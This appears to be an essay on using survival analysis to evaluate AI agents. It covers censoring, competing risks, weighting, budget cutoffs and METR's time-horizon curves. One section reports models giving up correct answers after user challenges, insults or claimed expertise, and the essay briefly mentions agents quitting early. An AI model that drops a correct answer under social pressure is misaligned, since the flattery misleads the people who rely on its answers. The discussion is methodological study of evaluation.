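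Reusing the same prompt is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to generalise, as with CEO-Bench's single random seed. All 165 runs of one model in one condition share the same wording. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) groups runs by task to calculate the intraclass correlation (ρ), and we can group them by the 512 combinations of model and condition. If ρ were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the 84,540 runs would count as about 1,700 independent ones for estimating an average over similar combinations. More repetitions would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 512 / 0.3, or about 1,707.

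*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this correlation to plan how many runs each configuration of an agent needs. Its target is a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the configurations' average scores reflects real differences. With ρ at 0.3, ten runs per configuration would be enough. Most of the other 155 runs would have been more useful for testing new wordings, games or models.

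### Time to the first wrong answer

Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to conversations. They asked nine models 700 questions on 39 subjects, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and challenged each answer up to eight times. Some challenges were mild ("Are you sure?"), while others insulted the model, claimed expertise or suggested a wrong answer. The study covers 36,951 turns, but at most 6,300 conversations (9 × 700). It groups the turns by conversation, which doesn't account for the fact that a hard question may cause several models to fail.

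They compared three families of model. A Cox model assumes no particular shape for the hazard over time, but it does assume that each covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. An accelerated failure time model assumes that covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure. A random survival forest combines many decision trees and makes neither assumption about covariates. They tested the models on held-out conversations, measuring how often each model correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail first, and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities.

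| Model | Correct rankings | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, basic | 86.1% | 0.344 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 87.4% | 0.180 |
| Weibull with interactions | 86.9% | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 84.5% | 0.190 |

The rankings are similar, so the case for the accelerated failure time models depends on their Brier scores, and there is reason to doubt those scores. Predicting 50% for every conversation at every turn would score 0.25, better than the Cox model. The log-normal accelerated model has an error of 0.000 at turn eight, which would require it to predict exactly which conversations survive. Many survive, including 52 of the 140 in a test of an early-warning monitor. More likely, the scoring left out censored conversations or counted them as failures at turn eight, so a model could get a perfect score by predicting that no conversation survives.

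Li and colleagues explain the difference by showing that some covariates violate the Cox model's assumption of a constant multiplier. But a Weibull model with fixed covariates makes the same assumption, so the violation can't explain why the Weibull model does better. They also conclude from the violation that risk accelerates during a conversation, but this doesn't follow, because a Cox model allows the underlying hazard to rise or fall freely.

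Their main finding about covariates is that abrupt drift, a sharp change in meaning from one user message to the next, raised the hazard by a factor of 1.2 for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Accumulated drift was associated with a lower hazard. However, the challenges come from eight fixed templates, so drift depends largely on which challenge follows which, and an insult may raise the hazard for reasons unrelated to how much its meaning differs from the previous message. In the accelerated models, accumulated drift is also measured over the whole conversation. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift, so it would look protective even if it had no effect.

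### Beyond step 20 and turn eight

If the marshmallow hazard stayed at 0.7% per step, half of the agents that passed the first step would have eaten after about 100 further steps. That is five times as long as the longest runs, and another 84,540 runs of the same length would provide no evidence about those later steps. The late rise in Llama's hazard might continue in a longer game, or it might be a reaction to the deadline, since the prompt states how many of the 20 minutes have passed.

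*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* extrapolates beyond the last observed turn with a Markov chain, in which the chance of switching between right and wrong answers depends only on whether the current answer is right. Unlike time to first failure, this approach allows for a model recovering after a wrong answer. For Gemini 1.5, the predicted long-run accuracy is about 8% below first-turn accuracy, assuming the switching probabilities observed over a few turns stay constant.

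A longer marshmallow game would still be a poor substitute for running a company. The agent makes only one kind of choice, and no debts or unfinished orders carry over from step to step. Eating may not count as a failure when the prompt tells the agent to be a child who craves sweets. When Manakina and colleagues removed the age and the craving, nearly all agents waited to the end. Most of the failures in their data therefore came from instructions that an agent managing a business wouldn't receive.

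## WebShop: telling a budget stop from a failure

A run of the marshmallow game ends when the agent eats or when time runs out. Most agent runs can also end because the agent finishes the task, produces unreadable output or loses its connection to the model. An analyst must decide which endings count as failures and which as cutoffs, and this decision can matter more than the choice of estimator.

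Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had to distinguish budget stops from failures in 500 runs of WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. The agent used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. At every step, it searched or clicked and stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task correctly. The study aimed to test how good those probabilities were.

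| How the run ended | Runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished and the benchmark gave a result | 163 | Outcome known |
| The run reached its budget of 30 steps | 145 | Censored |
| The agent's output was malformed | 192 | Excluded |

Raghu and colleagues fixed the budget in advance, so reaching it gives no information about a run beyond what its first 30 steps already show. A stop for malformed output, however, is caused by the agent. The agent program allowed two repair attempts per step, and an agent that still couldn't write a readable action was probably struggling. Treating its run as censored would assume that it had the same prospects as the runs that continued.

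### The two censoring assumptions

Let T\* be the step at which a run's outcome is settled, C the step at which the evaluator's rules would stop it, and X the task. The run lasts Z = min(T\*, C) steps. Δ is 1 if we see the outcome and 0 if the stop comes first. Y is 1 if the agent succeeds, or would have succeeded with more time, and H is the full record of the run up to step Z. The assumptions are

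1. T\* ⊥ C | X
2. Y ⊥ (C, Δ) | H

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

The first assumption is that the stopping point is unrelated to how long a run on the same task would take to settle. This is close to the independent censoring condition introduced earlier, except that T\* covers successes as well as failures. The second assumption is that the stop adds no information about success once we know everything that happened before it.

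A fixed budget satisfies both because C is the same for every run. The condition "given X" matters when an analyst pools different tasks. Raghu and colleagues also used three other benchmarks, with budgets of 7, 16 and 50 steps chosen partly by difficulty. If runs from these benchmarks were pooled in one survival curve, an early cutoff would indicate a particular kind of task.

Stopping a run because it looks likely to fail breaks the first assumption. It also breaks the second if an operator acts on something that isn't in the log, such as a warning from a colleague, because the stop is then evidence about how the run would have ended. Statisticians call this informative censoring. If a monitoring program uses only the recorded history, its decision adds no information to that history, and an analyst can in principle correct for it.

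### How the cut-off runs changed the score

The censored runs averaged 30.0 steps because they all stopped at the 30-step budget, while the finished runs averaged 9.88. Raghu and colleagues think harder tasks used up the budget, which is plausible, but length alone is weak evidence of trouble. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by software agents in which longer runs failed more often, but the relationship reversed once the analysts controlled for task difficulty.

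The agent's stated confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the cut-off runs were going worse, its confidence didn't reflect that.

Raghu and colleagues first rescaled the probabilities to fit the results, then scored each probability F as ln F if the run succeeded and ln(1 − F) if it failed, giving more weight to early steps. A perfect score is zero. The 163 finished runs averaged −0.816 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Adding the 145 censored runs raised the average by 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188), to −0.657.

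The shift does not mean that the agent did better than it first seemed. Nobody knows how the 145 runs would have ended, so the calculation uses a shortcut and scores each one as a failure. The exact score for a cut-off run would be

q ln F + (1 − q) ln(1 − F),

where q is the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. The shortcut sets q to zero.

A comparison forecast that gives every run the same probability also improved. Its score rose by 0.162, slightly more than the agent's. We can infer from its published scores that this probability was 38%, or 118 successes in 308 runs, which counts every cut-off run as a failure. Among the 163 finished runs, 118 succeeded, or 72%. A forecast of 38% is therefore much too low for the finished runs, but it does better on the cut-off runs because the scoring assumes that they all failed.

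If q were 24%, the constant forecast's score would rise by only 0.11, and if q were 72%, it would not rise at all. The 24% comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, where Raghu and colleagues resumed 87 cut-off runs up to ten times each. About two thirds of those runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. WebShop's q could be quite different, and the interval from 0.133 to 0.188 doesn't include that uncertainty.

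### Malformed output can be the failure event

Excluding malformed output makes sense in a study of stated probabilities, and including those runs as censored would have changed the score by only about 0.04 nats. The exclusion is much more serious when estimating time to failure, because a customer whose shopping agent stops with unreadable output doesn't get the product.

Of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues kept, 45 (15%) finished with the wrong result. If malformed output also counts as failure, 237 of all 500 runs (47%) failed. Analyzing only the 308 runs would leave out four fifths of those failures and make the agent look far more reliable than it was.

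This failure depends on both the model and the agent program. The program required four tagged fields at every step, and a more tolerant one might have let some of the runs continue. The rate also varied greatly between tasks. With the same model, malformed output ended only 13 of 2,000 HotpotQA runs and 2 of 2,290 runs on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. A failure time based on malformed output should therefore be reported with the name of the agent program and the number of retries it allowed.

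### Finishing the task is a competing outcome

An agent that has bought the right product can no longer fail at buying it. Statisticians call an event that rules out the one being studied a competing outcome, or competing risk. If we treat finished runs as censored in a Kaplan–Meier estimate, we assume that they would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the runs still going.

Take ten invented runs with a budget of 30 steps:

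| Step | What happens | Runs still going beforehand | Share failed, Kaplan–Meier | Share failed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One fails | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | Five finish the task | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | One fails | 4 | 32.5% | 20% |
| 20 | One fails | 3 | 55% | 30% |
| 30 | Two reach the cutoff | 2 | 55% | 30% |

Three of the ten runs failed, but one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve gives a failure probability of 55%. The failure at step 12 lowers the curve by a quarter of its current value because only four runs are still going, even though five others have already finished safely.

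The right estimate is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a run has failed by time t when it could also have finished first:

I(t) = sum of G(tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ over all failure times tᵢ up to t.

As before, dᵢ is the number of failures and nᵢ the number of runs at risk. G(tᵢ) is the estimated probability that a run has neither failed nor finished before tᵢ. At step 12 this probability is 0.4, so the failure adds 0.4 × 1/4, or 10 percentage points. As with the Kaplan–Meier curve, the formula is needed only when cutoffs are staggered.

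Medical researchers have the same problem with hip replacements, because a patient who dies can't need a second operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods on 84,843 operations in Denmark. Treating deaths as censored gave a ten-year failure risk of 8.5%, against a cumulative incidence of 7.2%. At five years, when fewer patients had died, the figures were 4.3% and 4.1%.

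The error can be larger for agents because many runs finish early. Excluding malformed output, the WebShop runs had 45 failures in about 5,960 steps. If the hazard were constant and successes were treated as censored, an estimated 20% of runs would fail by step 30, compared with the 15% that actually did.

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the higher figure as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. For an agent, that would be the risk of failure on a task that never finishes. But this reading requires finishing and failing to be independent, which *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls untestable. Independence is also unlikely for agents, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Dividing failures by exposure still gives the failure rate while agents are working, but it is a mistake to convert that rate into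 the share of runs that will fail.

### Other ways a run can end

The best guide is whether the ending would have come at the same time if the agent had been doing better or worse. The table suggests a default for each ending:

| Ending | Treatment in a time-to-failure analysis |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget or end date | Censored |
| Task finished correctly | Competing outcome |
| Malformed output after all retries | Failure |
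| Provider outage | Censored at the outage |
| Exhausted quota | Censored, unless the agent's own heavy use exhausted it |
| Context overflow | Failure, if the agent would have the same limit in real use |
| Operator steps in on a schedule | Censored |
| Operator steps in because of trouble | Failure, or informative censoring |
| Agent quits before finishing | Failure |

Evaluators often replace runs that an outage interrupts. In *Morpheus AI*, Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents that build simulations of living tissue. They restarted runs after sandbox failures, exhausted service quotas and provider problems, but counted time-outs and invalid model files as results. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also repeat runs that fail because of infrastructure, but only once. By contrast, *PAST-Bench* (2026) scores any crashed or timed-out run as zero and doesn't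 repeat it, which can count a provider's fault against the agent.

Replacing interrupted runs can make a lifetime estimate too low, just as dropping cut-off runs does. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate, with a mean lifetime of 400 days, and outages occur at the same rate. If we discard every interrupted run and start again until one fails without an outage, the recorded lifetimes will average 200 days. It is better to keep the interrupted run as censored and add the new one to the sample. The choice hardly matters for two-hour runs but could matter a lot for two-week runs.

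A context overflow happens when the agent's accumulated input no longer fits in the model's context window. *AgentBench* (2023) recorded it separately from invalid formats, invalid actions and task limits, and *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tracks it as one of four failure modes. Agents that repeat themselves fill their context sooner, so it would usually be wrong to treat an overflow as an independent cutoff. If the evaluator set an artificially small limit, the overflow is more like a token budget, which can also be an informative cutoff.

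When an agent decides to stop, we need to know whether it had finished the task. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), an agent in a simulated physical environment ends its run with a report, which the benchmark checks against the true state of the simulation. A correct report of success is a competing outcome and a false one is a failure. The benchmark also counts running out of steps as failure, which is reasonable for measuring how often agents finish within a budget, but would record the cutoff as the failure time in a lifetime analysis. *Async-RBench* (2026) avoids rewarding agents for quitting early by giving zero for any planned events that had not reached the agent when it stopped and keeping those events in the denominator.

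The label on a run's ending may not be enough to classify the run as failed or censored. In Raghu and colleagues' tests on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, 70 of 278 runs ended in a "tool error". The fault could have been in the tool or in the agent's request. An analyst without the logs can calculate the result twice, once counting these runs as failures and once as censored, and publish both figures.

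### Weighting by the probability of remaining uncensored

When censoring is informative, Raghu and colleagues suggest methods such as inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. The idea is to let runs that continued stand in for similar runs that were stopped. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, describe the calculation for clinical trials. The analyst fits a model that predicts pₖ, the probability that a run still under observation is stopped at step k, from its history. A run that is still going at step t then gets the weight

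W(t) = product of 1 / (1 − pₖ) over all steps k up to t.

Suppose eight agents each run a simulated company. On day 100, four of the companies are short of cash, and an operator stops three of those four runs to save money. The fourth had a one-in-four chance of continuing, so it gets a weight of 4. The four runs with enough cash had no chance of being stopped, so each keeps a weight of 1.

If the fourth company goes bankrupt and the healthy ones all reach the end, an ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a failure share of 1/5, or 20%. The weighted estimate is 4 / (4 + 4), or 50%, which is right if the three stopped companies would also have gone bankrupt. If the fourth company recovers instead, the weighted estimate is 0%, so the result depends on a single run.

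The method has two main requirements. First, the model must include everything that affects both stopping and failure. Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) warn in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* that weighting can't fully correct for unmeasured factors. An operator's unrecorded hunch would be one such factor.

The second requirement, called positivity, is that every kind of run has some chance of continuing. If the operator had stopped all four struggling companies, no run would be left to represent them. With a rule such as "stop every run with less than $10,000", the method fails even when the log is complete. Small samples can have the same gap by chance. Xuan and colleagues list both problems. The smallest trials in their simulations had 200 participants, far more than the three to five runs of a typical long agent test.

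Even when some similar runs remain, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Stabilised weights replace the 1 on top of each fraction with an average probability of continuing. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) found in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* that this usually improves precision. It can also increase bias if the model of the outcome is wrong. Another remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* shows that this makes survival curves more stable but adds bias.

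An evaluator who stops unpromising runs to save money can avoid much of this problem by letting a random quarter of them continue. Each continued run then has a known weight of 4, so the evaluator doesn't need to model the operator's judgement. This method still requires enough unpromising runs for several to continue.

With only a handful of runs, simple bounds are more informative than weights. In the eight-company example with one observed bankruptcy, the failure share is 1/8 (13%) if all three stopped companies would have survived and 4/8 (50%) if none would. This range does not include the added uncertainty from having so few runs.

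## EvidenceAgentBench and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: would cut-off runs have finished?

The 145 WebShop runs that reached their budget might have gone on to buy the right product, but nobody continued them. One way to learn more is to raise the cutoff and run the agents again, as Gumus (2026) did in *EvidenceAgentBench* with agents that search the medical literature.

### Doubling the message cap

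EvidenceAgentBench contains clinical questions whose answers appear in recent Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a treatment. In its harder condition, the search tools hide the review and all later publications, so the agent must rely on earlier studies. Four open-weight models each attempted 40 questions once, with a cap of 40 messages per run. Of the 160 runs, 43 reached the cap without an answer, and 42 of those came from three of the models.

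The ranking depends on how we treat these runs. Answers score between 0 and 1, and a run without an answer gets zero or close to it. With these scores, nemotron-3.5-super comes first with 0.570 and ornith-1.5 last with 0.320. If we drop the runs without an answer, ornith (0.621) overtakes nemotron (0.584), although ornith answered only 20 questions and nemotron answered 39.

In November 2026, Gumus reran the other three models on the 24 questions where any agent had reached the cap, this time with a cap of 80 messages. The middle column below is based on the number of reruns that went past message 40.

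| Agent | Answers in first runs | Answers in reruns by message 40 | Answers in reruns by message 80 | Change in mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 11 | 13 | 24 | +0.295 (0.163 to 0.410) |
| ornith-1.5 | 4 | 10 | 17 | +0.286 (0.167 to 0.416) |
| qwen3.8 | 15 | 10 | 20 | +0.072 (−0.094 to 0.238) |

For muse-glimmer, the mean score per submitted answer was about 0.60 in the first runs and 0.57 in the reruns, so its whole gain came from answering more questions. Its new mean on these questions was 0.569, close to the 0.562 that nemotron scored on them with 40 messages. Gumus therefore doesn't treat the original ranking as a property of the models.

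Of the 42 runs that reached the cap the first time, 15 finished within 40 messages on the second attempt, 20 finished using more, and 7 ran out again. The 27 reruns that passed message 40 without an answer are the better comparison, because all the original runs had done the same. Of these 27, 20 (74%) finished by message 80, with an exact 95% interval from 54% to 89%. The share for all 42 reruns is higher, at 35 of 42 (83%), because it includes the 15 that finished within 40 messages, which none of the original runs did.

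Luck had a large effect on single runs. Of the 30 reruns whose first attempt had finished within the old 40-message cap, 12 went past message 40, and four of those reached the new cap. Ornith submitted 13 more answers in the rerun, but the number submitted within the old cap also rose by six. Some of its gain would probably have appeared if Gumus had repeated the test with 40 messages, because the rerun covered only questions on which some agent had run out of messages.

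The reruns also differed in other settings. The context window grew from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens, the time limit from 15 to 30 minutes and the total token limit from 400,000 to 3 million. These changes made room for the longer conversations, which reached up to about 69,000 tokens. A software update also changed top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words when a model generates text, from 1.0 to 0.95. Gumus did not measure its effect. The agents gave a similar number of answers by message 40 in both rounds (30 and 33), so the new settings probably didn't make them much faster or slower overall.

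### Continuing a run or starting again

A fresh attempt discards everything the first run had done, both the useful work and the mistakes. Whether that helps depends on the run.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) interrupted two small models while they reasoned about mathematics problems, then compared continuing with starting again at the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exactly matched comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 30 failed runs of a coding agent. From step 7 on average, fresh attempts with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

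Each result comes from cases that favoured it. Bulut's comparisons used reasoning that already led to frequent success when continued, and Shen and colleagues picked the points where restarting looked at least 10 percentage points better. We therefore can't use either result to decide which option is better for a typical cut-off run, but together they show that a fresh rerun can overestimate or underestimate the chance that continuing would succeed.

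To learn whether the cut-off runs would have finished, an evaluator has to save each run at the cutoff and resume it with only the cap changed. The evaluator has to resume each run several times, because a single continuation can't show how likely the run was to finish. Raghu and colleagues resumed HotpotQA runs this way.

Restoring the environment is often the hard part. Shen and colleagues repeated every recorded command in a fresh container and checked that the files and outputs matched, which worked for 70 of 94 runs. They then gave the agent its old messages and let it continue with a new random seed. They used an average of 331 continuations per run to trace how its chance of success changed over time. Restoring runs would be much easier for EvidenceAgentBench, because its agents only read from databases and the saved conversation contains nearly everything they need to continue. Continuing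 each of the 42 cut-off runs five times would mean 210 continuations, and the original 160 runs took only about nine hours on a laptop.

### Slow agents and stuck agents

A far higher proportion of runs were cut off in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of long computer tasks, and nobody extended their budget. Agents had 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software, and could use only text commands. Each task has several graded parts, and a run resolves the task if it earns at least 95% of the credit.

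The first version, from July 2026, covered 15 models in 690 runs. Agents left 660 of these unresolved. In 518 of them (78%), the agent was still working when time ran out. In another 124, the agent stopped by itself, and the remaining 18 ended in technical errors.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can do many steps correctly but can't reliably turn them into a finished product in time. The runs that timed out were far from complete, averaging between 10% and 35% credit depending on the model. But credit at minute 90 doesn't show whether an agent was still making progress. One agent with 30% might have finished in another two hours, while another might have been repeating the same failed repair since minute 20.

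In Bulut's experiment, as the budget for fresh attempts rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of the harder problems that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Results at the smallest budget alone would not have shown that Ministral-3 was the model that mainly needed more tokens.

The agents in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench also differ in speed. MiniMax M3 averaged 314 steps per task in 90 minutes, while GLM 5.1 averaged 120 in about the same time. GLM 5.1 may have been slower because it reasoned longer at each step, its commands took longer to run or its provider was busy. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures agents on reasoning problems, notes that elapsed time includes delays in serving the model and overhead from the agent program.

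The number of timeouts also depends on how the tasks were chosen. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. We should therefore expect many runs to use up the 90 minutes.

Harder tasks can also make timed-out runs look worse than they are. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the 3.8% of runs that reached a five-hour cap scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the others, a gap of 12.5 points. Within each of the three difficulty levels, the gap was 6 to 9 points. The overall gap is larger partly because runs on the hardest tasks time out about twice as often.

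### When a timeout should count as a failure

Counting every timeout as a failure gives an estimate of the probability that an agent finishes correctly within the budget. That probability depends on speed as well as ability. Suppose one agent would eventually solve 80% of tasks but needs more than 90 minutes for three quarters of those, while another would solve 30%, all within an hour. With a 90-minute budget, the first scores 20% and the second 30%.

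For a user with a deadline, that's the right ranking. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of start-up prompts and countdown links that disappear before a slow agent can click on them. Speed can also be worth measuring in itself. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, treats producing a first model quickly and improving it over time as separate capabilities.

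A score of this kind applies only to the budget used in the runs. *SpecPath* (2026) includes the budget in its definition of an agent, since a timeout can turn a nearly complete program into a failure. Terminal-Bench (2025) removed a score from its leaderboard because a company had changed the time limits, so the result was no longer comparable with the others.

A run that hits a strict deadline may still have succeeded, since the agent may have finished the work and been checking it when time ran out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench pass, because the tests check only the state the agent leaves behind. By contrast, TML-Bench records a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file.

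Evaluators can show the effect of speed by reporting success at several deadlines. *CheckerBench* (2026) does this at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, counting only work completed by each deadline, and AlphaDiana rescores its runs at 17 lower limits. This method needs no new runs, but it works only for limits below the original one. A 90-minute test can show how many runs had succeeded by minute 30, but not how many would have succeeded by minute 180.

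The ranking can change along such a curve. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) compares a small language model with a fixed rule for guiding a problem solver. In its tests, the model solved 38.2 of 100 problems per attempt within five minutes, and the rule solved 37.0. Within 15 minutes, the rule solved 44.2 and the model solved 43.0.

### Time to finish and time to failure

When a run is cut off in the middle of a task, its time to finish and its time to failure are both censored, meaning we know only that each is longer than the cutoff. The EvidenceAgentBench reruns mainly provide evidence about time to finish. They show that many agents finish between messages 40 and 80, but not how long an agent can keep searching before it fails. Even an unlimited budget wouldn't show when an agent that finished would have failed, because finishing is a competing outcome that ends the run.

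The agents that ran out of messages kept looking for better sources instead of writing an answer. They made a median of 22 searches but read papers only three times. They hadn't visibly broken down, since at least 99.5% of their search queries were different from one another. An analyst could call this prolonged searching a failure, but would need a rule for when the failure began, such as the tenth search in a row without reading anything.

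For Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a rough estimate of the time to failure depends heavily on whether timeouts count as failures. Runs averaged about 83 minutes, excluding the model Hy3, whose average of 176 minutes doesn't fit a 90-minute limit. The 690 runs therefore add up to about 960 hours of exposure. If a failure means stopping with the task unresolved, there were 124 failures, or one every 7.7 hours. Including the 518 timeouts raises the total to 642, or one every 1.5 hours.

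The first figure is a valid rate within the 90 minutes, averaged over very different models. Using it for longer runs would be unsafe, since agents are probably more likely to stop as they come to believe the work is complete. The second figure is wrong because it counts cutoffs as failure times, a familiar mistake.

### Do agents recognise a doomed run?

Some runs were probably beyond recovery before they were cut off. An agent that recognised this could stop early and save the rest of the budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could recognise this in puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. After recording each run, they showed the model its own history up to each turn and asked it either to estimate how much more budget it needed or to declare the task impossible.

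In failed runs, the models still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

A prediction of "feasible" can be correct even if the run later fails, because a run with an even chance of success at that point will fail half the time. But Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that many failing runs are already very unlikely to succeed by then, at least in software repair. In 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through, usually before the agent had changed any code. It took a median of six more steps, in runs of about 60, before the researchers could establish that success was very unlikely.

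Newer models also have trouble judging this from a transcript. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to mark the first mistake in a run, and each model marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting wherever these models marked a mistake would have lowered the success rate.

The late warnings in BAGEN are still useful. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But in a time-to-failure study, these stops would be informative censoring.

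### Telling agents the budget

An agent that knows its budget may work differently, for example by skipping checks, choosing an easier method or submitting an unfinished answer just before the budget runs out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) presents a method that shows the agent its used and remaining budget at every step, so that it can adapt its strategy.

If agents do adapt to the announced cutoff, their finishing times depend on it, so we can't infer from a longer run what would have happened under a shorter deadline. *Learning How to Cube* can make this inference because its time limit only stops a run and doesn't influence any decision.

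Agents can run out of budget even when they have been told the limit. In EvidenceAgentBench, agents were told in the prompt that they had about 15 tool calls within 40 messages and should submit their best answer before running out, but three of the four models still ran out in 42 of 120 runs. In *MorpheusAI*, agents could check the remaining time whenever they liked, and only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the four-hour limit. But the 225 runs typically took 70 minutes, so the generous limit may explain this better than the ability to check the time.

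Gumus left the prompt unchanged in the reruns, so agents with 80 messages were still told they had 40. This helps isolate the effect of the enforced cap, because the agents had no reason to plan for a longer search. But every answer after message 40 came from an agent that had already overrun its stated budget. An agent told about all 80 messages might finish more often because it could plan its work, or less often because it would start writing later. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) separates the effects of the stated and enforced caps by checking which one an agent's first block of actions follows. EvidenceAgentBench lacks a comparison set of runs with 80 messages both announced and enforced.

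## METR's time horizons: a half-life read from task lengths

The best-known estimates of how long a task an AI agent can handle come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives agents many separate tasks, rather than one long simulation as CEO-Bench does, and records whether each run succeeds. The tasks take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

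The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a five-hour horizon might therefore need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person five hours.

### The logistic fit

The suite METR has used since January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. For most of them, METR paid specialists to do the task against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Barry (2026), in a research note for METR, gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

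p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), then fall in a straight line against the logarithm of t, which makes this a logistic regression. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

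The horizon at any other success rate follows from h and β. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β was about 1. On the same curve, it has a 20% chance of completing a task of about four hours.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work a task contains, which gives

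S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this assumption, the 50% horizon is a half-life, measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing a day's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing two days' work correctly. Ord suggested that the hazard could be constant because a task is a long chain of steps, failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and agents rarely recover from mistakes.

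If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. The curves differ more on long tasks. At four hours, a half-life of 59 minutes gives a 6% chance of success, compared with 20% on the logistic curve.

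### Data without failure times

To treat these results as survival data, let T be the amount of work, in human minutes, that an agent would complete before making a mistake that ruins its run. METR never observes T. If the agent completes a task of length t, we learn only that T is greater than t, so the run is right-censored at t. If it fails, we learn only that T is less than t, since the mistake could have come at any point in the task.

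Statisticians call this current status data. A survey that asks people of various ages whether they have had chickenpox produces the same kind of data, because no answer gives the age at infection. Each success contributes S(t) to the likelihood and each failure contributes 1 − S(t), whereas a bankruptcy on a known day contributes the density f(t).

Apart from its weights, METR's regression maximises this same likelihood, with the logistic curve (which survival analysts call log-logistic) as S(t). But we can't estimate a half-life by dividing exposure by failures, because we don't know how much exposure a failed run had. If we used the task's length, an agent that misread the instructions of a 16-hour task in the first minute would get credit for 16 hours of successful work.

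Not knowing the failure time also makes the estimate less precise. Under a constant hazard, a run on a task as long as the half-life gives 48% as much information about the half-life as an exactly observed failure time. A run on a task an eighth as long gives 8%, because success is almost certain, and a run on a task eight times as long gives 12%. No task length gives more than 65%. Hundreds of runs on short tasks therefore give little information about the horizon of a strong model.

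### The interval for Claude Opus 4.5

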